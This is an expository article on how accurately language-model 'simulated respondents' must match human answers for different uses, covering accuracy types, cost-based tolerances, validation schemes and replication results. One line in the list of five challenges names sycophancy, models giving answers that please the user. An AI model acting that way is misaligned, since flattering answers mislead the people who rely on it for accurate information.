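# How accurate simulated human judgments must be for different uses, from pilot studies to personalized AI

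## Simulated respondents and the kinds of accuracy they can have

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer questions as a particular person, or kind of person, would. The researcher gives the model a description, such as "a 40-year-old Hispanic man", followed by a survey question, and records the reply as if a person had given it. Repeating this with a few thousand descriptions produces a dataset that looks like survey data and costs very little. The technique dates from the early 2020s and has spread from political science to psychology, economics, marketing and AI development.

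People want simulated answers for different reasons. A psychologist with twenty candidate messages and money to test four can use simulated answers to pick the four. A pollster may want to estimate what share of a country holds some opinion. A research team may recruit fewer people than usual, make up the difference with simulated respondents, and use the real answers to correct the simulated ones. A company that sells an AI assistant may want to predict what one user would prefer, to adapt the assistant to her. A ministry may want to predict how the public would react to a policy that nobody has tried yet.

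The remaining use is training AI. A reward model scores an AI system's outputs as people would. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns to give the preferred output a higher score, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Developers can also use the scores to choose among several finished outputs. Simulated respondents can replace the people who make the comparisons, and a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation, can replace the people who talk to the system. An individual reward model is one meant to predict a single person's preferences.

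### From demographic prompt to digital twin

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Most simulated respondents are created only by putting a description of the respondent before a question, which changes those probabilities.

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) called a set of simulated respondents a "silicon sample" and gave the method an extensive early test. They used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. For each participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory from up to ten recorded facts, such as race, age, party, churchgoing and state, and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". Because the participants were a representative sample, using their backstories corrected for the skewed mix of people who write on the internet.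 Donald Trump's simulated share of the two-party vote was 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the participants, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. A six-point error is small for showing that party identification predicts votes, but large for a poll. The simulated vote matched the participant's real vote in 85 to 89% of cases, depending on the year. Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans but was only 53% for pure independents in 2020, barely above chance.

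Argyle and colleagues hoped to find what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relations between ideas, attitudes and social context in the model mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the generated answers from human ones; they should be able to infer the backstory from the answer; the answer should follow naturally from the backstory; and the answers together should show the same patterns of relationship as human data. They proposed no numerical thresholds and said they did not expect the model to reproduce a specific individual.

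Later work put more information into the prompt, and some of it aimed to simulate individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built five simulations of each of 1,052 US adults. The five used, respectively, only demographics, a paragraph the person had written about themselves, the person's survey answers, the transcript of a two-hour interview, and both the interview and the survey. A simulated respondent built from extensive data about one real person is called a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), each twin is based on one participant's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. Developers can also change a model's weights, not just its prompt, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on human answers.

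Researchers have choices to make even when they use a plain demographic prompt. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) focuses on four: the model, its temperature (how randomly it picks each word) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the method for sampling answers on a scale. Some researchers skip the role-play and ask the model to predict, as an outside expert, how people will respond.

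By 2025 there were enough disappointing results to need sorting. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that defends simulation as a research method and considers it ready for pilot studies, grouped the problems into five challenges:

- Diversity: simulated answers vary less than human ones. In a game where players pick a number from 11 to 20 and gain by choosing exactly one less than their opponent, models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people ranged far more widely around a median of 17.
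- Bias: the simulation misrepresents particular groups. This is a matter of accuracy, so it can cut against fairness. A model that makes half of all simulated chief executives women is biased in this sense, because about 90% of the real ones at the largest US firms are men.
- Sycophancy: the model gives answers that please the user, a habit it picks up from training as an assistant.
- Alienness: the answers look human, but a non-human process produces them. Simulated personality tests can match people in broad outline and go wrong on the single items.
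- Generalization: accuracy on familiar surveys and populations may not carry over to new ones, which are usually the reason for running a study.

### What can be right or wrong

The five challenges are causes and symptoms of error. Which errors matter depends on which of several quantities the simulation is meant to estimate.

If half of a sample reads a message about road safety and the other half reads nothing, the difference between their average answers is the effect of the message. A simulation gets the direction of the effect right if its average moves the same way as the human average, even if the distance differs. Matching the size of the effect is harder. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation of the answers, so a simulation can also get the effect size wrong if its answers vary too much or too little. If the simulated difference is exactly right but the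 answers are only 70% as spread out as human ones, the calculated effect is about 1.4 times the human one. Park and colleagues measured that 70% on a standard US social survey when their simulations had only demographic information.

A marginal is the distribution of answers to one question across a population. Two marginals can have the same mean but be very different. For example, the mean is 5 if half the population answers 0 and half answers 10, and also if everyone answers 5. Relations between variables are how answers to one question vary with answers to another, such as whether people who trust the courts also trust the police. Argyle and colleagues' fourth criterion, "pattern correspondence", is about these relations.

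Person-level accuracy is how well the prediction for a particular person, such as Ana, fits that person. Defining it properly requires splitting an answer into components, as *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) does. In the example below, three invented people rate three statements from 0 (disagree entirely) to 10 (agree entirely).

| | Fuel taxes should rise | Most people can be trusted | The country needs more roads |
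|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 (+3) | 5 (−1) | 1 (−2) |
| Ben | 5 (0) | 8 (+2) | 2 (−1) |
| Chloe | 2 (−3) | 5 (−1) | 6 (+3) |
| Item mean | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The item mean is the average human answer to one question. The number in parentheses is the deviation, which is the person's answer minus the item mean. Person-level accuracy is how well the predicted deviations match the same people's actual deviations.

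Part of each deviation is an accident of the day. Ask Ana about fuel taxes again next month and she may answer 6, which is one point above the mean instead of three. If her settled view lies two points above, then mood or careless reading added a point on the first occasion and took one away on the second. So:

answer = item mean + stable part + noise

Separating the last two terms, the stable part and the noise, takes repeated answers from many people. Suppose people answer twice, and the noise is unrelated between occasions and the variance is the same both times. Then only the stable part can make the two sets of deviations agree, so the correlation between them equals the stable part's share of the variance. That share is also the retest ceiling, the most variance a predictor could explain even with a perfect record of everyone's stable part, because people change their own answers. If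 the share is one half, for example, the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations cannot exceed 0.5, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.71. Measured shares are covered under personalization, where they matter most.

Ahn and colleagues then divide the stable part in two. One part is a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers than others to nearly everything, and the other is specific to particular questions. Ana's three deviations add up to zero, so everything that distinguishes her in this table is question-specific. Such differences are hard to infer from a general description. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports a similar point from Nicole Meister, a graduate student at Stanford: someone's dislike of self-driving cars suggests that they dislike technology, but a taste for war books doesn't help much in predicting whether they like mysteries.

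### Shuffled and shifted predictions

Let a simulation reproduce all nine answers exactly, and then hand its predictions to the wrong people. Ana gets Ben's row, Ben gets Chloe's and Chloe gets Ana's. The item means are still 5, 6 and 3. The marginals are intact too, because the fuel-tax column still holds an 8, a 5 and a 2. So are the relations between variables, since each row moved as a block: the correlation between wanting fuel taxes and wanting roads was −0.94 and remains −0.94. But the predictions now miss the people they are supposed to describe by 3.1 points on average, and the correlation between predicted and actual deviations has dropped from 1 to −0.5. (It goes below zero because this particular rotation sends everyone somebody else's answers. Averaged over all six ways of handing out the rows, the correlation is exactly zero.)

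Rotating only the fuel-tax column keeps the distribution of answers to each question perfectly accurate, but it also loses the relations between questions. The correlation of −0.94 becomes +0.76, and a reader of the simulated data would wrongly conclude that people who want higher fuel taxes also want more roads.

Ahn and colleagues reassigned digital twins' predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times. Each time, the modest association between predicted and actual deviations nearly disappeared. The original predictions therefore contained some information about the specific people the twins were modeled on, which a check of means or marginal distributions could not have shown.

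If we add 2 to every one of the exact predictions, the item means become 7, 8 and 5, and a pollster should not use the simulation. The ranking of people stays the same, with Ana still favouring fuel taxes more than Ben does, and Ben more than Chloe does. An experiment's estimated effect would also stay the same, provided the same 2 points were added to the treated and untreated groups, because the constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons also tolerate a constant error, because the comparison depends only on the difference between two scores.

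One more simulation belongs in the comparison, the laziest possible, which predicts the item mean for everybody.

| Predictions | Item means | Marginals | Relations between variables | Correlation of deviations | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | right | right | right | 1 | 0 |
| Exact, then rows shuffled | right | right | right | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| Exact, plus 2 | 2 too high | shifted | right | 1 | 2.0 |
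| Item mean for everybody | right | no spread | none | undefined | 1.8 |

The last row shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead. That simulation has no information about Ana, Ben or Chloe, yet its average miss is smaller than that of a simulation that ranks them perfectly. It also correlates 0.52 with the nine human answers, only because people agree more with the statement about trust than with the one about roads. Ahn and colleagues examined 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers. Thirty-five checked item means and nothing more demanding, and eleven checked distributions. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and all six averaged an error or agreement measure, the sort of score on which the simulation in the last row does well.

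Real simulated respondents somewhat resemble that last row, but with a separate mean for each profile. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own. The simulated answers correlated 0.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer of people who share the profile. The real participants' answers correlated only 0.44 with that average, so the models' answers were more typical than the people's. The simulated answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual participant's answers. Noise in the human answers accounts for some of that gap, and neither model was at the frontier in 2026. Even so, such a simulation would be a poor guide to individuals,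 though it might be useful for comparing broad segments of a population.

Accurate predictions of individuals' answers don't guarantee other kinds of accuracy. In Park and colleagues' study, the prompted simulations given the most information about participants matched their survey answers almost as often as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The two rates were within seven percentage points of each other. But the average strength of correlation between pairs of questions was 0.21 in the simulated data and 0.12 in the human data, so a researcher using the simulated data would have overestimated how strongly attitudes are related.

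No single score covers all the uses, and a ranking of simulations by one score may not hold for another. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares its own system, which runs on one graphics card, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 400 cells of opinion-survey data. Their errors in the distribution of answers were nearly identical, at 0.0608 and 0.0607 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The smaller system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for Opus 5.5. This comparison gives a pollster who needs only the distributions no reason to prefer either system, but it slightly favors the smaller one for someone who wants to know which groups lean further than others.

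## How to state the accuracy a use requires

A simulation can be right about one quantity and wrong about another, so "accurate enough" means little until someone names the quantity and the use. A fidelity requirement does that. It states which quantity must match human answers, for whom, and within what error, for a given use. (Fidelity is how closely simulated answers match human answers in a stated respect.)

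For example, an electricity supplier might consider offering a cheaper rate for charging electric cars when wind and solar output is high. This case comes from *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026), but the percentages and sums of money used here are hypothetical.

| Part of the requirement | What it states | Entry for the charging tariff |
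|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | The human fact the user wants to know | The share of customers with electric cars who would move their charging into the cheap hours |
| Population and subgroups | Whose answers or behavior must match | All such customers, and separately those with and without a private charging point |
| Decision | What the user will do with the result | Launch the tariff if at least 30% would move |
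| Cost of each kind of error | What the user loses by acting wrongly in each direction | $200,000 on average, for launching a tariff that few people use or shelving one that would have worked |
| Tolerance | The largest error the use can bear, fixed before anyone compares simulated and human answers | A typical error of 5.8 percentage points |
| Human reference | The human data that count as the right answer | Meter readings that show when households charged under earlier tariffs |
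| Baseline to beat | The cheapest prediction that needs no simulation | The average share from earlier tariffs |
| Validation data | The cases on which the user tests the simulation | Several earlier tariffs for similar customers, with results the model cannot have seen in training |

Some of these entries are easy to get wrong. The supplier cares about when people charge, so the human reference must be meter data. Survey answers about willingness to shift charging times would measure a different target quantity, because people don't always do what they say they will.

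Accuracy within subgroups matters because their errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose 60% of customers have a private charging point and 60% of those would shift, while only 10% of the others would, so 40% would shift overall. A simulation that predicts 40% for both groups gets the total right but misses the groups by 20 and 30 points. The supplier would launch a tariff that mostly rewards people with private charging points, believing that it helps everyone equally. Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups by what constrains people's behavior, which makes access to a private charger more informative here than age or sex. They also recommend choosing the subgroups before anyone sees simulated data.

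### From costs to a tolerance

The tolerance in the table follows from the money at stake. Suppose a survey of customers costs $15,000 and the simulation costs almost nothing. The survey would sometimes lead to the wrong decision too, so only the additional mistakes count against the simulation. Simulating makes sense if

added chance of a wrong decision × loss from a wrong decision < cost of asking people.

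Dividing $15,000 by $200,000 gives 0.075, so the supplier can accept an error rate up to 7.5 percentage points higher. If the survey would lead to a wrong decision 9% of the time, the simulation becomes the worse choice when it would do so more than 16.5% of the time.

When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the accuracy requirement needs a separate term for each. Suppose launching an unwanted tariff loses $300,000 and shelving a good one loses $100,000. Raising the chance of the first mistake by five percentage points uses up the whole $15,000, as does raising the chance of the second by fifteen. The direction of a simulation's errors therefore matters. Kutzner and colleagues expect simulated respondents to overstate uptake, because people often fail to take up an offer when they haven't heard of it or can't manage the paperwork, and models trained to be helpful are bad at imitating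 people's inability to do things. In this example, overstating uptake leads to the more expensive mistake, launching an unwanted tariff.

A limit on wrong decisions is not yet a limit on the error in the estimated share. To get from one to the other, the supplier needs to know how often an estimate falls on the wrong side of 30%. Assume that the planners' uncertainty about the true share is a bell curve centered on 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Assume also that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of *s* points, and are unrelated to the true share. The chance of a wrong decision is then

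arctan(*s*/10) / π.

A survey with *s* = 3 leads to the wrong decision 9.3% of the time. Adding 7.5 percentage points gives 16.8%, which corresponds to *s* = 5.8. The simulation's typical error can therefore be about twice the survey's. That error has to include any bias that all the simulated respondents share, which simulating more of them cannot reduce.

The tolerance also depends on what the planners already believe about the true share. If their uncertainty has a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, the same calculation allows an error of 8.1 points, because the true share is more often far enough from 30% that a moderate error would not change their decision.

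Requiring too much accuracy also costs money. If a simulation raises the rate of wrong decisions by 3 percentage points, its expected cost is $6,000, and a supplier that insists on the survey wastes $9,000. If it raises the rate by 12 points, its expected cost is $24,000, and a supplier that relies on it also wastes $9,000. Being too strict loses more when nobody can afford the survey. If the alternative is a guess that is wrong half the time, a simulation that is wrong a quarter of the time saves $50,000 on average, even though its error rate is well over the 16.8% limit, which applies only if asking people is a real option.

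### Precedents in testing and engineering

Psychologists have long set different standards for different uses of a test. Their usual measure is reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between people, which also sets the retest ceiling. In *Psychometric Theory* (1978), a standard textbook, Jum Nunnally considered a reliability of 0.70 enough for early research and saw little point in going much above 0.80 for basic research. For important decisions about individuals, he set a minimum of 0.90 and a goal of 0.95.

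Decisions about one person require a more reliable test than research on group averages does. On a test with a standard deviation of 15, the typical error in one person's score is 8.2 points at a reliability of 0.70 and 3.4 points at 0.95. If a researcher averages the scores of 100 people, the measurement error at 0.70 falls to 0.8 points, because independent errors mostly cancel. A school admission decision based on one person's score has no such averaging to reduce the error.

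This reasoning applies only in part to simulated respondents, because a single model usually produces all the answers and its errors can all be in the same direction. Suchecki and Florès found that each of their two models shifted answers by a different amount. The stricter standard for individuals still makes sense, but a user can't assume that errors will cancel out in a simulated average.

A closer precedent comes from engineering, where the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 40 covers physics-based computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration adapted the standard's main concepts to AI in a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). Under this draft, a drug company first states the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and whether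 other evidence will also bear on the question. It then rates the model's risk on two scales. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer to the question would be, however the company arrived at it.

FDA wants stricter performance criteria for models with higher risk, and it gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence of an error is again high because a wrong volume could cause medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures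 a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

The two scales are a rough version of the cost formula. Consequence corresponds to the loss, and influence affects how often a model error leads to a wrong decision. The draft contains no numerical thresholds. It concerns evidence about the safety, effectiveness and quality of drugs, so it is a precedent for simulated respondents rather than a general rule about them. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft published in 2025.

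### Levels of evidence for simulated respondents

Kutzner and colleagues have proposed the most detailed scheme of this kind for simulated respondents. They object that researchers mostly check whether simulated answers match survey answers, while the people who commission the work want to know what customers or citizens will do. Their main test, the behavioral criterion, is therefore whether a simulation predicts the observed behavior of the group it represents. Self-reports are still a legitimate target if the question is about opinion or experience itself.

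Four diagnostic levels help to locate the fault when a simulation fails:

- Location (L0): do the means and proportions match?
- Dispersion (L1): do the answers vary as much as human answers, neither less nor more?
- Response process (L2): do repeated questions, new wording and changes of order affect the answers as they affect people's?
- Structure (L3): do the relations between variables match?

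A separate experimental comparison, labeled E, tests whether a treatment moves simulated answers in the same direction as human answers and by about the same amount. Researchers should make every comparison within each subgroup they named beforehand.

For L1 to L3, the standard has both a lower and an upper limit, so a simulation can fail by being too consistent. Kutzner and colleagues give an example from human surveys. When people rate their satisfaction with life in general and then with one part of it, the two ratings correlate at about 0.32; in the reverse order, the correlation is about 0.67. Simulated respondents with perfectly consistent views would show no such change, and someone testing a questionnaire on them would wrongly conclude that the order of the questions doesn't matter.

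The evidence that Kutzner and colleagues require depends on the use:

| Use | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| Exploratory: generating hypotheses, checking question wording | L0 to L2 within the human range for each relevant subgroup, and disclosure of any subgroup without human data |
| Substitutive: standing in for a human sample when comparing groups or conditions | The same, plus a structure that is comparable across the groups (L3), a match on known experiments (E), and some human answers to correct the simulated ones |
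| Predictive: forecasting the response to a policy or product before its introduction | Predictions of behavior in each relevant subgroup that do at least as well as simple baselines |

They note that Hullman and colleagues draw a related line between exploratory and confirmatory research.

The standard in the last row is very demanding. Kutzner and colleagues know of no behavioral validation of simulated samples outside laboratory tasks and economic games. By their standard, nobody has yet shown that simulated respondents are fit to forecast what people will do in ordinary life. Such a strict standard seems right for a tariff or a health program, where a wrong forecast is expensive.

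The first row is less convincing. A researcher who wants to know which of twenty messages works best needs the order of the effects. A simulation whose answers are all two points too high fails at L0 but still gets that order right. A simulation could also pass L0, L1 and L2 and still rank the messages badly, because only E covers experimental effects, and the scheme doesn't require it for exploratory use. The levels work better as a list from which researchers choose according to the quantity they want to estimate.

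The scheme is a proposal without new data, and its authors have a commercial interest. Four of the seven are founders or employees of Artificial Societies Ltd., which sells simulated audiences, and the company paid for the other three's working time. They disclose this, and their own checklist covers who ran a validation and any ties between the validator and the seller. The standard is stricter than common practice, so it isn't obviously meant to promote the company's product, but a company that helps write a test has an advantage in passing it.

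Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, start from the kind of claim a researcher wants to make. They focus mostly on simulations in which many simulated people interact, as in a market or a social network, and they distinguish three levels of claim: qualitative patterns in the group, quantitative facts about the group, and the path of one individual. If the simulated average matches the human average but the behavior varies too little, they would allow only claims about qualitative patterns. In their example, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. A model reproduced the popular human guesses of 33, 50 and 66 but rarely chose anything in between, so its guesses show where people cluster but not what share of them do. If the average is wrong as well, Wu and colleagues doubt that the simulation can teach much about people.

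They also reviewed 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared the simulation with a human benchmark, and all 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variance. Nine of the 21 addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarize, and only four of these checked both averages and variance. But 18 of the 21 made only qualitative claims about groups, so the weak validation did less harm than it might have.

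Kutzner and colleagues would accept a forecast backed by behavioral evidence, while Wu and colleagues think prediction should not be a main goal of social simulation. For the tariff, Kutzner and colleagues' position is more useful, since the supplier needs a number and can check earlier forecasts against meter readings. The limits that Wu and colleagues set make more sense where people influence one another. If each household shifts its charging only after enough neighbors have done so, the result depends on how much households differ in how many neighbors they wait for, and a simulation of near-identical households could get even the direction of the change wrong.

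### Why validation for one use does not transfer to another

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated respondents that succeed in one use also succeed in others. Sellers would like to validate a product once and then offer it for everything. This work comes from the same company, and its results are unfavorable to the technique. The eleven tests cover how simulated respondents react to repeated and reworded questions, whether questionnaires still measure what they should, and whether distributions, group differences and experimental effects match human ones. The benchmark uses twenty human data sources and nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning switched off or set low.

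No model was best on every measure. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the human distribution of answers on a personality questionnaire, but on another personality dataset it had the highest rate of contradictions, such as agreeing with both a statement and its opposite. Its rate was 24%, compared with 8% for people. In an experiment that varied who delivered a policy argument, the average human effect was 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The average error in the simulated effect ranged from 0.23 points for Grok to 1.10 for Claude, which is about twice the human effect.

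In one comparison that involved no language model, Chidichimo and colleagues generated artificial personality data by drawing each answer separately from the real distribution for that question. This necessarily reproduced the distributions closely, but the correlations between personality traits were off by 0.17 on average. A second statistical method, which also models how the answers relate, was off by only 0.04.

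Simulated answers can be accurate for groups and inaccurate for individuals for the same reason. In Suchecki and Florès's data, people's recorded attributes explained 19% of the variance in their answers. The same attributes produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the simulated answers, measured on the same scale. Following the profile this closely helps researchers compare profiles, because averaging removes most of the differences between people with the same profile, but it makes predictions about one person less accurate.

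Validation can also become outdated. Wu and colleagues cite Bisbee and colleagues' finding that simulated survey results generated in April 2023 differed from those generated that July. A requirement should therefore name the model version and call for a new test whenever the version changes.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Even with one model and one target quantity, the analyst still has many decisions to make. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these decisions matter. He used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. He simulated all 85 in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the demographic profile and how the questions were grouped.

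Among the real participants, the two scales correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, and small changes in settings had large effects. The closest configuration, at 0.24, used GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature moved the correlation to −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. Any of these settings would look reasonable in a methods section. An analyst who tried several and reported the most convenient result could have supported nearly any conclusion about how the two beliefs relate.

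There was also no generally good configuration to recommend. Those that ranked people better on the first scale tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the scales. Cummins also repeated an analysis by Argyle and colleagues, which tested whether simulated answers reproduce the pattern of associations among eleven survey variables. Their original simulated data matched the human pattern with a correlation of 0.72. In Cummins's analysis, 53 of 66 configurations gave usable results, with correlations ranging from 0.23 to 0.84. The best one used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with a full profile, a combination that had done worse than most in the study of the two scales.

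The first result is harder to interpret because the sample had only 85 participants. When Cummins split them in half, the human correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24, and the simulated correlations were off by about the same amount, 0.26. The human data were therefore too noisy to distinguish good configurations from ones that matched by chance. But that noise can't explain why the simulations disagreed so much with one another. Their range was just as wide among configurations with the temperature at zero, where chance plays little part in the model's choice of words. The models are also old, though the more recent ones that Chidichimo and colleagues tested are just as uneven from one test to the next.

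Cummins recommends that researchers write down the intended use, the human benchmark and the criterion of success before they generate any data, and ideally register them publicly. Researchers who want to find a good configuration should search on one part of the human data and test the winner on the rest. When he tried this in the study of the two scales, the best configuration missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the half of the data used to choose it and by 0.381 in the other half. In the larger study, with 500 people, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80, so the procedure can work if there are enough human data to choose by.

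### Arbitrary tolerances and missing human data

A rough estimate of the loss is often enough to decide whether a simulation is accurate enough. The supplier doesn't know that a mistake will cost $200,000, so the tolerance of 5.8 points is less exact than it sounds. But if the loss could be anything between $100,000 and $400,000, the acceptable added error is between 3.75 and 15 percentage points. A simulation that adds 2 points is then accurate enough whatever the loss turns out to be, and one that adds 20 is not. The supplier needs a better estimate of the loss, or a survey, only if the simulation adds between 3.75 and 15 points.

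The objection is stronger for basic research, where nobody can quantify the harm of a wrong conclusion. Wu and colleagues want researchers to set thresholds for acceptable divergence from human data, by consensus or by pooling past results, but no such thresholds exist yet. Nunnally's figures show that a convention can be useful without being derived from anything. But a single threshold for the whole field would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, so any convention would have to set different thresholds for different uses, as Nunnally's did.

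Missing human data are a harder problem. Many people want simulated respondents precisely because real ones are hard to reach, and Kutzner and colleagues admit that their framework offers no good solution for groups nobody has surveyed. Surveying a small sample helps only a little. With 30 respondents and a true share near 30%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points in either direction, far too wide to judge whether a simulation is within 5.8 points. Reducing the margin to 5.8 points takes about 240 respondents per subgroup, and that covers only one tariff. A supplier needs data on several tariffs to estimate the simulation's typical error.

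The usual substitute is to validate the simulation on the nearest cases with data, such as other tariffs or neighboring regions, and assume that the new case is similar. Success on one task has transferred poorly to others, so this assumption deserves little trust unless the simulation has already predicted whole cases that the analyst held back. Without such a record, nobody can show that the simulation meets the tolerance, and its result is only a hypothesis.

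The user can still change the decision so that it depends less on the simulation. The options FDA lists for a model that isn't credible enough include adding other kinds of evidence and adding controls to limit the harm. The supplier could limit the harm by offering the tariff to 500 households first. If that cuts the loss from a mistake to $20,000, the acceptable added error rises from 7.5 to 75 percentage points, which almost any simulation can meet. The meters in those homes will also provide the missing human data.

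## Pilot studies and hypothesis screening

A pilot study is a small trial run before the main study. Researchers run pilots for several purposes, which don't all need the same kind of accuracy from simulated respondents. Pilots still look like the safest use for simulation, since their results are rarely published and the later study with real people should expose any mistake.

| Pilot task | What the simulation has to get right | Error it can bear |
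|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a questionnaire or design | The misunderstandings that real people would have | False alarms, which a researcher can check by looking at the item |
| Predicting an effect's direction | Whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome | Any error in size |
| Ranking candidate treatments | The order of the effects | Any exaggeration that is equal for all candidates |
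| Planning the sample size | The effect's size relative to the spread of answers | A small overstatement, about 13% in the example below |

### Faults in questionnaires and designs

A language model can spot some faults in a questionnaire without simulating respondents, such as a question that asks two things at once or a missing answer option, by reading it as an editor would. The accuracy of the simulation matters for faults that appear only when people answer, such as an instruction that many of them misread. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of check among the exploratory uses of simulation.

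Predicting average answers correctly is weak evidence that a simulation can find such faults. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual and one on an astrology textbook, and predict the average answer to every item before 600 people filled them in. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that the predictions correlated 0.71 with the real averages for the psychiatric questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrological one. Yet the astrological questionnaire was worse, because answers to items meant to measure the same trait were less consistent with one another.

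Product designers have a similar task when they run first-click tests, in which people see a picture of a web page or app and click where they would start in order to do something, such as activate a membership. The designer learns whether people look in the right place and, if not, where they go instead. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used GPT-4.1 to repeat twelve such studies that organizations had run for their own purposes, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. The model received the picture and a description of the sample. It also received a list of the clickable elements, because it could not reliably locate elements on the screen by itself.

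In 71% of the tasks, the element with the most simulated clicks was also the one people clicked most. In 53% of the tasks, the distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from the human one. People clicked an average of 9.0 different elements per task, while the simulation clicked only 5.4 and usually put the overwhelming majority of its clicks on a single element. Some elements that people often chose got almost no simulated clicks. Most importantly, people sometimes clicked labels that resemble the right one but mean something else, and the simulation never did. Designers run the test to find these mistakes.

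Neither GPT-5.2, with or without extended reasoning, nor more detailed personas usefully improved the results. All three authors list an affiliation with UXtweak, whose platform organizations use to run such tests, so they have an interest in the result. Testing two OpenAI models on twelve studies isn't enough to support their conclusion that language models can't predict more complex user behavior. But missing the misunderstandings is a serious failure for this use, and matching the favorite element doesn't make up for it.

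### The direction of an effect

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, ran the largest replication of published psychology experiments with simulated participants. They randomly selected 50 articles published between 2015 and 2024 in five psychology and management journals, and repeated the articles' 156 text-based experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They ran each model as many times as the original study had participants. Each time, the model read one version of a scenario and answered as "a person invited to participate in an experiment". The study has since appeared in *Nature Computational Science* (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*), but the figures here come from the preprint.

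Cui and colleagues counted a significant human effect as reproduced if the simulated effect was also statistically significant and in the same direction. GPT-4 reproduced 72.7% of main effects, DeepSeek 76.2% and Claude 80.6%. For interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, the rates were between 46% and 63%. Regardless of significance, GPT-4 matched the direction of the human result for 79.7% of main effects and 61.8% of interactions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

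Researchers had to adapt the prompt for 35.3% of the studies, for example because a model ignored an essential part of the scenario. These experiments had already worked with people, so if the runs had been pilots, they would have wrongly suggested that many sound designs were flawed.

Other tests give similar results for direction, with some notable failures:

- Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, repeated a study in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, all reproduced the direction of the label's effect. In people, the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in ratings. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for Llama.
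- *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine experiments in operations management and eleven models. Alibaba's Qwen-72B reproduced seven of the nine, but nearly every model failed at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting time affects purchases.
- *Simulating Public Opinion* summarizes a test in which GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments. It was right about 78% of the time, and less often in studies on gender or outside the West.
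- Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, present 2026 pilot results from rerunning parts of Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology studies with new participants. With varied personas, simulated and human results matched in significance and direction in 37.5% of studies, and without personas in 7.7%. The percentages fit a sample of only about 16 studies, so they are imprecise.

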